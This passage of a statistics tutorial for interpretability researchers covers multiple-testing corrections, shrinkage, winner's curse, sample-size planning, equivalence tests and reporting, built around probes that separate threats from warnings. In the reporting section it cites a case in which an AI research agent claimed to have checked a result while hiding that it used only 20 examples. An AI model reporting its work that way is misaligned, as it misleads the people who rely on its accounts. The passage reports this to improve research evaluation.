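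Permutation tests need many more shuffles when the researcher screens many pairs. The Bonferroni threshold for 190 tests is 0.05/190 = 1/3,800, so she needs at least 3,799 shuffles per test for any pair to pass. For 6,080 tests, she needs at least 121,599. She can avoid the shuffling by calculating the p-values from the known null distribution of the AUC.

Bonferroni correction also raises the minimum sample size. Seven threats and seven warnings can be labelled in 3,432 ways, so even perfect separation has a p-value of 0.00029, which is too high to pass. Eight of each can be labelled in 12,870 ways, so perfect separation has a p-value of 0.00008 and passes. If the template is the independent unit, screening 190 pairs with Bonferroni therefore requires at least eight templates per concept.

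### Pairs that share concepts

The 190 pairs come from only 20 sets of prompts, and each concept appears in 19 pairs. If the 50 held-out threats happen to be unusual, they can affect 19 scores at once.

This dependence doesn't change the expected number of false positives, because expected values add up whether or not the tests are related. But it makes false positives cluster, so some screens have very few and others have many, often involving the same concept. Finding that threats separate from six other concepts is therefore weaker evidence than six independent results.

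The strength of the dependence varies with the activations. Suppose the activations vary equally in very many dimensions, no concepts differ, and the researcher uses difference of means. The AUCs of two pairs that share a concept then have a correlation of about 0.25. The shared concept contributes half of the variance in each comparison, which would give a correlation of about 0.5, but the two fitted directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, which halves it. Pairs without a shared concept are uncorrelated.

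Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under some kinds of positive dependence, including one-sided tests on normal scores without negative correlations. The idealised case above roughly meets this condition. But if the activations vary mainly along one or two directions, the directions for two pairs can point opposite ways, and their scores can be negatively correlated. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence, but it can be much stricter, as the table shows.

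Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, but it wastes power when tests are nearly copies of each other, as with neighbouring layers. In *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* (1993), Westfall and Young describe a method that measures the dependence instead of preparing for the worst case. For the search over all pairs and layers, it works like this:

1. Keep the fitted directions. Shuffle the concept labels of all 1,000 held-out prompts, but keep each prompt's activations from the 32 layers together.
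2. Recompute all 6,080 AUCs and record only the highest.
3. Repeat both steps B times.
4. For each observed AUC, count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as high and call this number b. The corrected p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1).

If neighbouring layers give almost the same scores, the maxima are lower than they would be for independent layers. The AUC required for significance at the 0.05 level then falls below 0.75, towards the 0.70 required for a single layer. The method also needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni, since 999 are enough to reach a corrected p-value of 0.001.

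The problem is in the first step, because shuffling across all 20 concepts simulates a model in which no two concepts differ. The procedure therefore tests only the hypothesis that all 20 are alike, which could be false just because recipes differ from the other concepts. In that case, a low corrected p-value for threats and warnings would not necessarily mean that those two concepts differ.

Suppose the test uses the difference between class means, and all 20 concepts have the same mean along a direction. The standard deviation is 5 for threats and for warnings, and 1 for each of the other 18 concepts. After the shuffle, each class is a mixture of all 20 concepts, with a standard deviation of √((2 × 25 + 18 × 1)/20) = 1.84. The shuffled differences therefore vary only 37% as much as chance differences between real threats and warnings. A nominal 5% test of this pair alone would give a false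 positive 27% of the time.

The AUC avoids this error because its null distribution for one pair doesn't depend on the spread. But the shuffle can still misrepresent how the AUCs of different pairs vary together, which affects the highest of the 190 scores.

Shuffling labels within each pair is safer. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels of the 50 threats and 50 warnings, records the highest AUC over the 32 layers each time, and compares these maxima with the highest observed AUC. This gives one p-value for the pair that accounts for the choice of layer. She does the same for the other pairs and applies the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the 190 p-values. Differences among the other 18 concepts can't affect the p-value for threats and warnings, because the shuffle doesn't include their prompts.

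### What counts as the family

All these procedures depend on m, the number of tests in the family. A sensible rule is to include every test that could have led the researcher to make the same kind of claim. If she chose in advance to compare threats with warnings at layer 16, her claim about them rests on one test, even if she later explores the other 189 pairs. If she would have reported whichever pair gave the strongest result, the family includes all 190.

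Suppose she tries 190 pairs, 32 layers, two token positions, two separation scores and two methods for fitting the direction. That makes 48,640 tests, and the Bonferroni correction then requires an AUC of about 0.78. The AUC of 0.76 for threats and warnings would pass if she counted only pairs and layers, which make 6,080 tests, but it fails with all 48,640. Many of the tests are near-duplicates, so this correction is too strict, but leaving them out of the count would be too lenient. The within-pair shuffle accounts for the overlap if she repeats every test in each shuffle and records the smallest p-value.

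The family of tests also includes analyses that the researcher abandons. If she averages over all tokens, sees nothing and switches to the last token, she has run two searches, and deleting the first from her notebook doesn't reduce the chance of a false positive.

Hai and Li define two families of tests for their main claims. One contains the tests that compare ordinary text with text in which every sentence mentions a demographic group. The other contains 216 tests that measure how probe performance changes with the share of such sentences. Of the 162 results in the second family that are significant before correction, 159 remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 109 after Bonferroni correction. Hai and Li leave out a further set of tests, which measure detection rates across sample sizes, because they make no claim about any single result in that set. That is reasonable,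 but a reader who picks out one striking result would need to correct for all the tests in the set.

Liu and colleagues group their tests for correction differently in two parts of their study. In the first part, they take a direction for a figure of speech, such as metaphor, from text in one language and add it while a model writes in another. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction jointly to all 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech. The intended figure becomes significantly more common in 233 combinations and less common in 6. A false discovery rate of 5% allows for about 12 false positives among these 239 results, so all six decreases could be due to chance.

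In the second part, the direction comes from the language in which the model writes. The 88 tests are corrected separately within each of the four models, 22 at a time, and 61 increases are significant. Separate correction suits claims about each model. The total of 61 out of 88 is a claim about all four models, but separate correction probably does little harm to it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among significant results, and that share stays fairly stable when several lists with many findings are pooled. Separate correction would be a bigger problem with Bonferroni, because four families tested at 5% each have up to a 20% chance of producing at least one false positive overall.

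The same feature of the false discovery rate can let a weak result pass because many other results are strong. In the example above, the p-value of 0.012 failed at rank 4. If 45 other pairs had separated almost perfectly, it would have ranked 46th and passed, with a threshold of 46 × 0.05/190 = 0.0121. This is legitimate for the list as a whole, where one error among 46 matters little. But if the researcher discards the 45 obvious pairs and presents only the surprising one, the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

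### Choices that nobody counts

Correcting for multiple tests requires a list of the tests, and researchers often make choices that they don't list. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect and let the analyst choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Together, these four common choices produced a significant result in 61% of the experiments.

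Interpretability researchers can raise their chance of a false positive by repeating a test after removing odd prompts, changing the strength of a penalty or rewording the system prompt. Five independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive when no real effect exists. Each change may be easy to defend afterwards, which makes the problem hard to notice.

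*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) points out that even a researcher who runs only one analysis can have this problem. Suppose she looks at the histogram for threats and warnings, notices that short prompts blur the separation, and decides to analyse only prompts of at least ten words. She computes one p-value, but with different data she might have excluded long prompts or none at all, so the p-value doesn't describe what her procedure would do in repeated studies. A Bonferroni correction can't help because there is no definite number of tests to correct for.

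Such choices can greatly affect results even when everyone acts in good faith. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and reached different results. A researcher can limit the problem by fixing the analysis in advance, or by recording each choice as she makes it and checking whether the result holds under the alternatives.

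### Rothman's objection

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) rejected these corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. He argued that they reduce false positives only by missing more real effects. He also argued that their justification rests on a "universal null hypothesis", which treats chance as the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He thought scientists should not miss important findings because they are reluctant to follow leads that might prove wrong.

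The cost in missed effects can be large. Suppose one of the 20 concepts differs from the other 19, which don't differ among themselves. Then 19 pairs have a real separation and 171 do not. If each real separation has a true held-out AUC of 0.65, the procedures give roughly these results on average:

| Rule | Real separations found, out of 19 | False positives, out of 171 |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.05, uncorrected | 16 | 8.6 |
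| Bonferroni at 5% | 3 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 7 | 0.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 20% | 13 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction misses 16 of the 19 real separations. If the researcher only wants leads for further experiments, the uncorrected list is more useful, since about two-thirds of its entries are real.

Rothman's doubts about the universal null hypothesis also seem justified here. Few people would expect a trained language model to represent 20 different concepts identically, so they would learn little from rejecting that hypothesis.

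The Bonferroni and Holm corrections control the family-wise error rate whichever null hypotheses are true, so they remain valid when most pairs really separate. Even if a model distinguishes most concepts, a particular pair can still score high by chance.

Greenland and Robins (1991) replied to Rothman in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful*. They agreed with him when the only aim is to report and interpret the data, provided researchers give up the usual error-rate interpretation of their p-values. But when researchers use the data to make a set of decisions, such as which leads to pursue, Greenland and Robins disagreed with him and recommended adjusting each estimate based on all the others.

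Considering how many of the effects are likely to be real resolves part of the dispute. The uncorrected list in the table is useful because a tenth of the pairs have a real separation. Suppose the researcher instead screened 1,900 pairs, each with its own two concepts, and still only 19 were real. The uncorrected list would then contain about 16 real separations and 94 false positives. If 190 of the 1,900 were real, the list would be as reliable as before, although she ran ten times as many tests. Uncorrected results are therefore untrustworthy because real effects are rare, not because there are many tests. Rothman's advice works best for pairs that a researcher has good reasons to expect to differ, and worst for searches with no such expectations.

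How strict a screen should be also depends on how long it takes to follow up a lead. An interpretability researcher may need only an afternoon to write new prompts, whereas an epidemiologist may need years to collect new data. Quick follow-up favours a lenient screen, but it also weakens the case for publishing uncorrected results, since the researcher could have checked them first.

### Ranking, controlling false discoveries or shrinking

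A researcher can use a ranking without significance tests to choose what to study next. In the example with 19 real separations, the 20 highest-scoring pairs would include about 15 of them. But some pair will rank first even if none has a real separation, so she should compare the highest AUC with 0.66, the highest she could expect from 190 such pairs by chance. She should also expect the top pairs' scores to fall when she tests them on new prompts.

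Controlling the false discovery rate is better when the list is the result, as in a paper that catalogues which concepts a model separates. Readers then know roughly what share of the entries may be false positives. The usual 5% rate is only a convention, and 20% may be a better compromise for a list of pairs to investigate further. Holm's correction is more suitable when a single false positive would do serious damage, as in a safety claim about one pair.

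Neither method corrects the size of a separation. A hierarchical model does so by treating the pairs' true separations as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all 190 scores. Suppose pair i has an observed Cohen's d of yᵢ with standard error s, and the true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The best estimate of the true value is

μ + (yᵢ − μ) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

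The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every observed value towards the mean, an adjustment called shrinkage. If the observed values vary no more than sampling error would produce, τ is 0 and every estimate equals μ. If the true separations vary far more than the sampling error, each estimate stays close to its observed value.

With 50 held-out prompts per concept, the standard error s of d is about 0.2. Suppose the 190 observed values of d have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the true values is then about 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05, which is a fraction 0.05/0.09, or 0.56, of the observed variance. If threats and warnings were the highest-scoring pair, with a d of 1.0, the estimate would shrink to 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.64. The AUC would fall from 0.76 to about 0.68, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.60 to 0.75.

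Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every pair has the same number of prompts, but it can change the order when the numbers differ. Suppose another pair has a d of 1.2 from only ten held-out prompts per concept, which gives a standard error of about 0.45. Its fraction is 0.2, so its estimate shrinks to 0.4. This pair ranks above threats and warnings before shrinkage but below afterward.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that such models often make separate corrections unnecessary. Extreme estimates shrink the most in absolute terms, so fewer look important by chance. The benefit depends on whether the pairs have something in common. If 189 pairs hardly separate and one separates strongly for a reason specific to it, a model that assumes a normal distribution will shrink that pair's estimate too far. A model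 for the running example should also include a term for each concept, so that it doesn't treat 19 pairs that share the same threats as 19 independent pieces of evidence.

In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of the field, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the success of shrinkage and related methods to assumptions about structure. They also warn that good estimates don't guarantee valid measures of uncertainty. A shrunken d of 0.64 may therefore be a better guess than 1.0 even if the model is only roughly right, but the interval around it depends more heavily on the assumed distribution.

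## Confirming a result on fresh data

A hierarchical model estimates how inflated the best scores in a screen are, but checking that estimate requires new data. The researcher's 50 held-out prompts per concept no longer count as held out for her top-ranked pairs, because she picked those pairs using scores from the same prompts. She needs prompts that influenced neither the directions nor the choice of which pairs to test.

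### The procedure

Suppose threats and warnings came first in her screen of 190 pairs, and she wants to follow up the top five.

1. **Freeze the analysis.** For each pair, she saves the direction, its sign, the layer, the token position and any constants used to centre or rescale the activations. She also writes down the score, the null hypothesis, the p-value threshold, the number of new prompts and the rules for excluding a prompt.
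2. **Write new prompts from new templates.** More sentences from the old templates would only show that the result recurs for those templates.
3. **Run one test per pair.** She projects the new prompts onto the saved direction and computes the AUC and its p-value. With five pairs, a Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.01.
4. **Report all five results, whatever they are.**

Before she freezes a direction, she can refit it on all 100 old prompts per concept, because she no longer needs to hold out half of them for scoring. The new labels can't affect a frozen direction, so the simple null distribution of the AUC applies. If she compares the direction with a text-only classifier, she has to freeze that classifier too.

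If a retest fails and she then finds a better layer, the new layer is another exploratory result. It needs its own fresh prompts.

### Why a selected score falls

A pair's score in the screen is its true separation plus a sampling error, so the top-ranked pairs tend to be ones whose errors raised their scores. New prompts bring new errors, which average zero. Suppose all 190 pairs had a true AUC of 0.60, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.057. The top-ranked pair would average 0.60 + 2.73 × 0.057 = 0.76 in the screen and 0.60 on new prompts. Its AUC would fall more than halfway to 0.5, even though its separation is real.

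The fall is smaller when the true separations differ, because a high rank then partly reflects a strong separation. In the earlier hierarchical example, 56% of the variance in the observed values of d was real. If she retested the same directions, the scores would be roughly as follows:

| Rank in the screen | AUC in the screen | Expected AUC on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
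| 20 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Geneticists and neuroscientists call this overestimation the winner's curse. Stricter significance thresholds make it worse, as Yarkoni argued about brain-imaging correlations and *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* also notes. With 50 held-out prompts per concept, pairs with a true AUC of 0.65 have an average measured AUC of about 0.67 if they pass an uncorrected test at 5%, and about 0.73 if they pass a Bonferroni correction for 190 tests. Larger samples help. In simulated genetic screens in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, the share of significant effects that were badly overestimated fell as the sample size rose from 30,000 to 300,000.

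Scores can also fall further than selection explains. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, identified 332 genetic studies that had attempted replication. Most gave too little information to judge whether the replication had worked. The rest replicated worse than expected even after adjusting for the winner's curse, partly because studies reported the maximum size of the replication sample rather than the number of people tested for each genetic variant. An interpretability researcher would make a similar mistake if she reported 200 new prompts when her exclusion rules had left only 120 for some pairs.

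### How many new prompts

The required number depends on the smallest separation she wants to detect. With n examples split equally between the classes, the null variance of the AUC is about 1/(3n). A test passes if the observed AUC is at least z₁ standard deviations above 0.5, where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%. To pass 80% of the time, the true AUC has to lie another z₂ = 0.842 standard deviations higher. This gives

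AUC − 0.5 = (z₁ + z₂) / √(3n), so n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

Hai and Li recommend the same formula for planning audits. For a true AUC of 0.60, the denominator is 0.03, and the answer depends on how many tests she corrects for:

| Plan | Threshold per test | z₁ | Held-out examples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 0.05 | 1.645 | 206 |
| Five selected pairs | 0.01 | 2.326 | 335 |
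| All 190 pairs | 0.00026 | 3.467 | 619 |

Screening first therefore takes fewer prompts. To test all 190 pairs at once, she would need about 310 held-out prompts for each of the 20 concepts, or 6,200 in total. Her screen used 1,000, and retesting five pairs takes 5 × 335 = 1,675 more if no two pairs share a concept, for a total of 2,675.

The drawback of this saving is that the 80% applies only to pairs that reach the retest. If the other 189 pairs don't separate, a pair with a true AUC of 0.60 has only about a 40% chance of making the top five in her screen, compared with about 95% for a pair with a true AUC of 0.70. A small screen works for finding strong separations, but she would need a larger one to find weak separations reliably.

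She should not plan the retest around the score from the screen. At that AUC of 0.76, a single test seems to require only 31 new prompts. But if the true AUC is 0.68, the shrunken estimate, 31 prompts would detect it only about 54% of the time, and she would need 64. If she plans for 0.60, the lower end of the interval around that estimate, she again needs 206.

The formula uses the variance under the null hypothesis even though the classes differ. *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) warns that this can leave a study with too much or too little power. At an AUC of 0.60 the error is modest. If both classes are normal with equal variance, she would need 203 examples instead of the 206 the formula gives. In an extreme case, where 60% of the threats project above every warning and the other 40% below every warning, she would need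 about 235. The paper calculates the variances from earlier data for one group and, for the other, a dataset constructed to have the expected effect. She could do the same with the projections from her screen.

Related examples raise the required number much more. If she fills each new template in five ways, each template produces only one concept, and sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, she needs 618 sentences instead of 206 independent examples. Testing a cross-validated AUC also takes more data than testing a frozen direction. Hai and Li's widened null distribution almost doubles the requirement, from 206 examples to about 404.

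### Reading a low score

A low score on a retest may reflect too little data rather than no separation. With 206 new threats and warnings, an AUC of 0.53 has a p-value of about 0.23, but its 95% interval, about 0.45 to 0.61, includes the 0.60 she planned for.

The score can also be low because few of the texts carry the concept. Hai and Li model a dataset in which a fraction α of the texts in each class carries it, and the rest contain no information about the label. Let s be the distance between the two classes among texts that do carry the concept, in standard deviations, and suppose the uninformative texts lie halfway between them. When the AUC compares a random text from each class, both carry the concept with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)². The distance is s in the first case, s/2 in the second and 0 in the third,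 so the best possible AUC is

AUC(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Suppose the researcher retests her direction on forum posts that moderators have labelled as threats or warnings, but only 30% of the posts in each class contain anything that distinguishes the two. If d is 1.0 among those posts, the AUC across all the posts drops from 0.76 to 0.58, and she needs about 311 posts instead of 31 to detect the separation 80% of the time.

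Hai and Li's detectability threshold is the smallest α at which a test has the desired power. It is the value that solves

AUC(α) − 0.5 = (z₁ + z₂) / √(3n)

When AUC(α) is close to 0.5 because s is small, the solution is roughly α = 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n). For the forum posts this gives 0.29, close to the exact 0.30. When s is very large, AUC(α) − 0.5 approaches α(2 − α)/2, which does not depend on s. With n = 300, a one-sided test at the 5% level then has a 50% chance of detecting the concept if about 5.6% of the texts carry it, and an 80% chance if about 8.7% do.

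These figures assume the best possible direction. In Hai and Li's simulations, directions fitted to data needed a fraction 2 to 2.5 times as large for a 50% chance of detection. In their experiments on language models, probes separated demographic groups perfectly when every sentence mentioned one. When the data were diluted so that only 30% of 300 sentences mentioned a group, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, below the formula's upper limit of about 0.755.

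With about 300 sentences, a more flexible probe is unlikely to strengthen a weak result. Hai and Li repeated 72 linear-probe tests, each on 300 sentences, with two nonlinear classifiers. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 of the tests, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel classifier in 46.

### Supporting a claim of no useful separation

An equivalence test can show that a separation is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a range of AUCs she would treat as useless, such as 0.45 to 0.55. At an AUC of 0.55 (a d of about 0.18), a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 7% of threats, only slightly more than the 5% that random alarms would catch.

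She then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Their null hypotheses are that the true AUC is at least 0.55 and that it is at most 0.45. If she rejects both, she can claim the direction has no useful separation. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

This claim takes more data than detecting an AUC of 0.60. If the true AUC is exactly 0.5, each of the two tests may fail 10% of the time for an overall power of 80%, so z₂ is 1.282. The number of examples is

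n = (1.645 + 1.282)² / (3 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,142

With that many examples, an observed AUC of 0.52 has a 90% interval from 0.492 to 0.548, which fits inside her range and passes. With 206 examples, the interval for the same AUC would run from about 0.45 to 0.59, and she could not claim that there is a separation or that there is none. A wider range, from 0.40 to 0.60, would need only about 286 examples. She has to fix the range before she sees the score, because otherwise she could widen it until the interval fits.

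Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the direction and kind of prompt tested. The model may still separate threats from warnings along another direction or at another layer.

### New prompts, new wording, new seeds and new models

If the score holds on new prompts of the same kind, sampling error in the original prompts probably didn't produce it. Prompts with new wording test whether the direction depends on particular phrases. The researcher can keep the direction frozen for both tests, but has to refit it in each network when testing new training runs or new models.

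A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two copies of each of five language models. She fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers, then used linear probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The best AUC was at least 0.9997 in every model. On a different set of exam questions, the probes' AUC changed by less than 0.01 in four models and fell by about 0.09 in the fifth. But on paraphrases of the original questions, it fell almost to chance.

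Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface phrasing of the questions. But the direction worked on the exam questions, which also have different wording, so phrasing may not be the whole explanation.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result for a probe that detects correct answers. The probe was trained on original answers and reached an AUC of 0.926 on new questions whose answers were reworded only by adding a fixed opening, such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put". This shows that the probe still works after a prefix is added, but not that it works when the answer itself is reworded.

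When a frozen direction fails on new wording, the model may no longer separate the concepts, or it may separate them along a different direction. Refitting on part of the reworded data and scoring on the rest helps tell these apart. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues did this for true and false statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). They added typos, negated the statements, changed the word order and translated them into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on each version. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUC on one dataset started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Since the probes had been refitted, the decline can't be due only to an outdated direction. But a weaker signal would also make a direction harder to fit, so some of the decline may come from noisier probes.

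AUC can stay at its maximum even when the groups move closer together. In Hai and Li's test with paraphrases, the AUC for age in GPT-2 Small stayed at 1.000 while the estimated distance between the groups fell from 18.8 to 7.6. A replication with near-perfect AUCs should therefore also report a measure such as Cohen's d.

A researcher who tests a result across training seeds needs enough networks to reach statistical significance. If a concept pair doesn't separate in any of them, each held-out AUC is equally likely to be above or below 0.5. The p-value is then 1/32, or 0.031, if all five of five networks are above 0.5, and 0.063 if all four of four are. It also matters which part of the training she repeats. Zolfaghari used three seeds for one of the models, and its probes reached an AUC of 1.000 at the same layer each time. But the seeds changed only the further training, and all the copies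 came from the same original network, so their agreement is little evidence of what would happen in a model trained again from scratch.

### Stability under resampling

The researcher can look for some of these problems before she writes new prompts by resampling the old ones and repeating the analysis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for circuits, which are small sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. A typical method estimates how much each connection affects the output for each input, averages over the inputs and keeps the most important connections. Méloux and colleagues repeated this process on 100 resampled datasets for each of three small language models and three simple tasks, such as predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

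The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher for new datasets from the same generator (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799).

Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual connections vary with sampling noise. Part of the difference may also arise because the resamples repeat some inputs and leave out about a third of the originals. The average for paraphrases omits one of the three tasks, so the figures are not fully comparable.

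Much of the instability comes from variation across inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Analysis choices also mattered. In one model, changing how the method averaged and intervened produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

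Directions are also estimated from a limited sample, so the advice to resample and refit applies to them too, but the 0.8 threshold does not. A circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, so a tiny change in an estimate can change the circuit. A difference of means shifts gradually, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. The choice of a best layer is more like a circuit, since a small change in the scores can move it from layer 12 to layer 20.

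The usual measure of stability for directions is their cosine similarity, but a low value doesn't mean that they separate poorly. In the earlier example with 50 equally varying dimensions and a true distance D of 1.41, two directions fitted on separate sets of n = 50 prompts per class have a cosine similarity of about

D² / (D² + 2p/n) = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5

Each of them still reaches an AUC of 0.76 on new prompts. The researcher can use either one to separate threats from warnings, but she has little reason to call it the model's threat direction.

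The comparison should use separate sets of prompts where possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared the direction from 500 pairs of activations with directions from subsets of those same pairs. The similarity has to reach 1 as the subset grows to include all 500 pairs, even if another 500 pairs would give a different direction.

High stability doesn't show that a direction tracks the intended concept either. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted probes for chemical properties on 100 resamples. For nearly all properties, the median cosine similarity with the original direction was close to 1, but the paper warns that this is not evidence that the directions are free of confounds.

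### When new prompts repeat an old confound

New templates by the same researcher can repeat an old confound, such as using "you" in threats but not in warnings. Prompts written by a language model can have similar patterns, such as a stock opening for every warning. A larger retest on such prompts will make the p-value smaller without removing the confound.

If she suspects a particular confound, such as the word "you", she can separate it from the concept by writing half of the new threats and half of the new warnings with the word and the rest without it. The most informative comparison is between threats without "you" and warnings with it. The AUC for that comparison will be below 0.5 if the direction tracks the word and above 0.5 if it tracks threats.

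Hai and Li's experiments show why the new set should be balanced in this way. They trained gender probes on sentences in which gender was linked to the type of sentence, such as those about professions or traits, and tested them on balanced sentences. The AUC fell from 0.699 with no link in the training data to 0.615 with a strong link. A test set with the same link as the training set would probably have hidden this drop. The intermediate results were noisy, so the experiments support an overall drop but not a precise relation between its size and the strength of the link.

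Using examples from other writers is a better way to address confounds that nobody has thought of. The researcher can ask several people who don't know her hypothesis to write both threats and warnings, use several language models, or take examples from existing text. Each source has its own patterns, but they are less likely to match hers. If every writer provides examples of both concepts, she can also compute the AUC for each writer and check whether one writer accounts for the result.

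Some confounds come from the models rather than the prompts. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning alone changed a model's activations enough for a probe to detect it with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00, regardless of the training data. If a researcher compares one honest copy of a model with one dishonest copy, any accidental difference between the two will recur on every new prompt. Zolfaghari's further checks suggest that the trace of fine-tuning is largely distinct from the honesty-related signal. A more direct test would be to train several copies of each kind and score the probe on held-out copies.

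## Reporting exploratory and confirmed results

A researcher who reports an AUC of 0.76 for threats and warnings has to say whether it came from a comparison she planned in advance, the top of a ranking of 190 pairs, or a retest on new prompts, because readers can't tell from the number alone.

### What an exploratory report needs

Suppose she publishes the screen in which she scored all 190 pairs at layer 16 and threats and warnings came first. Readers need six facts to judge that score:

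| What to report | In the running example |
|---|---|
| How many pairs, layers and scores she tried | 190 pairs, one layer, one score (AUC) |
| How she chose the results she shows | Threats and warnings had the highest AUC |
| The full distribution of scores | Median 0.56, about 20 pairs above 0.66, highest 0.76, with all 190 in an appendix |
| The independent unit and its count | Prompts, with 50 per concept for scoring |
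| Whether the scores are held out | Yes for fitting the directions, no for ranking the pairs |
| A null reference value | 0.66, the average highest AUC of 190 pairs if none separates |

A report can mislead readers if it omits the number of examples behind a result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by AI agents, describes an agent that claimed to have checked its result with a correlation but didn't mention that it had used only the first 20 examples. An automated evaluator found the discrepancy when it ran the same check on the full dataset. Missing statistical significance was the most common consistency failure in the agents' reports.

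The researcher also needs to name the model, because layer 16 in one model may not correspond to layer 16 in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. He looked for heads that attend to the preceding token across four small models, each trained with nine random seeds. These heads emerged at similar points in training, but their positions in the network were less consistent.

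*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, discusses cherry-picked examples and unreported negative results as reasons to standardise evaluation. If the researcher prints only one histogram, she will probably choose the one for threats and warnings, which overlap less than any other pair. She could instead print the histograms for the pairs ranked 1st, 95th and 190th, so that she doesn't choose which ones to show. She could apply the same rule to individual prompts, printing the threats with the highest, middle and lowest projections to show readers where the direction fails.

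Unreported negative results distort the literature even if every published paper is honest. Suppose 20 research groups test the same concept pair in a model that doesn't separate it. There is a 64% chance that at least one group gets a p-value of 0.05 or less. If only that group publishes, readers will see its positive result without the other groups' negative results.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has a category for negative results, but it expects them to be surprising and to change how people approach an important question. A failure to separate one pair of concepts will rarely qualify, so an appendix with all 190 scores is a more realistic place to report it.

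### What a confirmatory report adds

For a retest, readers also need the analysis plan, the date the researcher finalized it, and every departure from it. She should describe how the new prompts differ from the old ones and how many remained after exclusions.

The report should include all five retests, even the failures. Showing each pair's screen and retest AUCs side by side also lets readers see how much of the original score was due to selection.

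### Sample wording

If she has only ranked the pairs, she could write:

> We compared all 190 pairs of 20 concepts at layer 16, which we had chosen in advance. On 50 held-out prompts per concept, the median AUC was 0.56. Threats and warnings had the highest AUC, 0.76. If no pair were separable, the highest of the 190 AUCs would average about 0.66. We have not tested this pair on new prompts.

If she has also corrected for the number of pairs:

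> Threats and warnings had a held-out AUC of 0.76 at layer 16 (p = 0.0007 after Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs). We selected this pair for its high score, so its true AUC is probably lower. A hierarchical model estimates it at 0.68 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.75).

After a retest on fresh data, the statement might be:

> We froze the directions for the five highest-scoring pairs and tested each on 340 new, independently written prompts, matched for length. Threats and warnings had an AUC of 0.68 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.74, p < 0.0001, threshold 0.01), down from 0.76 in the screen. Three other pairs also passed, but requests and commands did not (AUC 0.51, p = 0.37).

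An overclaiming version of the screening result would be:

> The model has a threat detector at layer 16 (AUC = 0.76, p = 0.000004).

This p-value would be correct only if she had planned to test this one pair. "Threat detector" also suggests that the direction responds to threats in general and that the model uses it, but she has only compared threats with warnings and hasn't intervened on the model. A better version is:

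> At layer 16, a linear direction separates our threats from our warnings (held-out AUC 0.76, the highest of 190 pairs, p = 0.0007 after correction). We have not tested whether wording explains the separation or whether the model uses this direction.

### What conferences and researchers ask for

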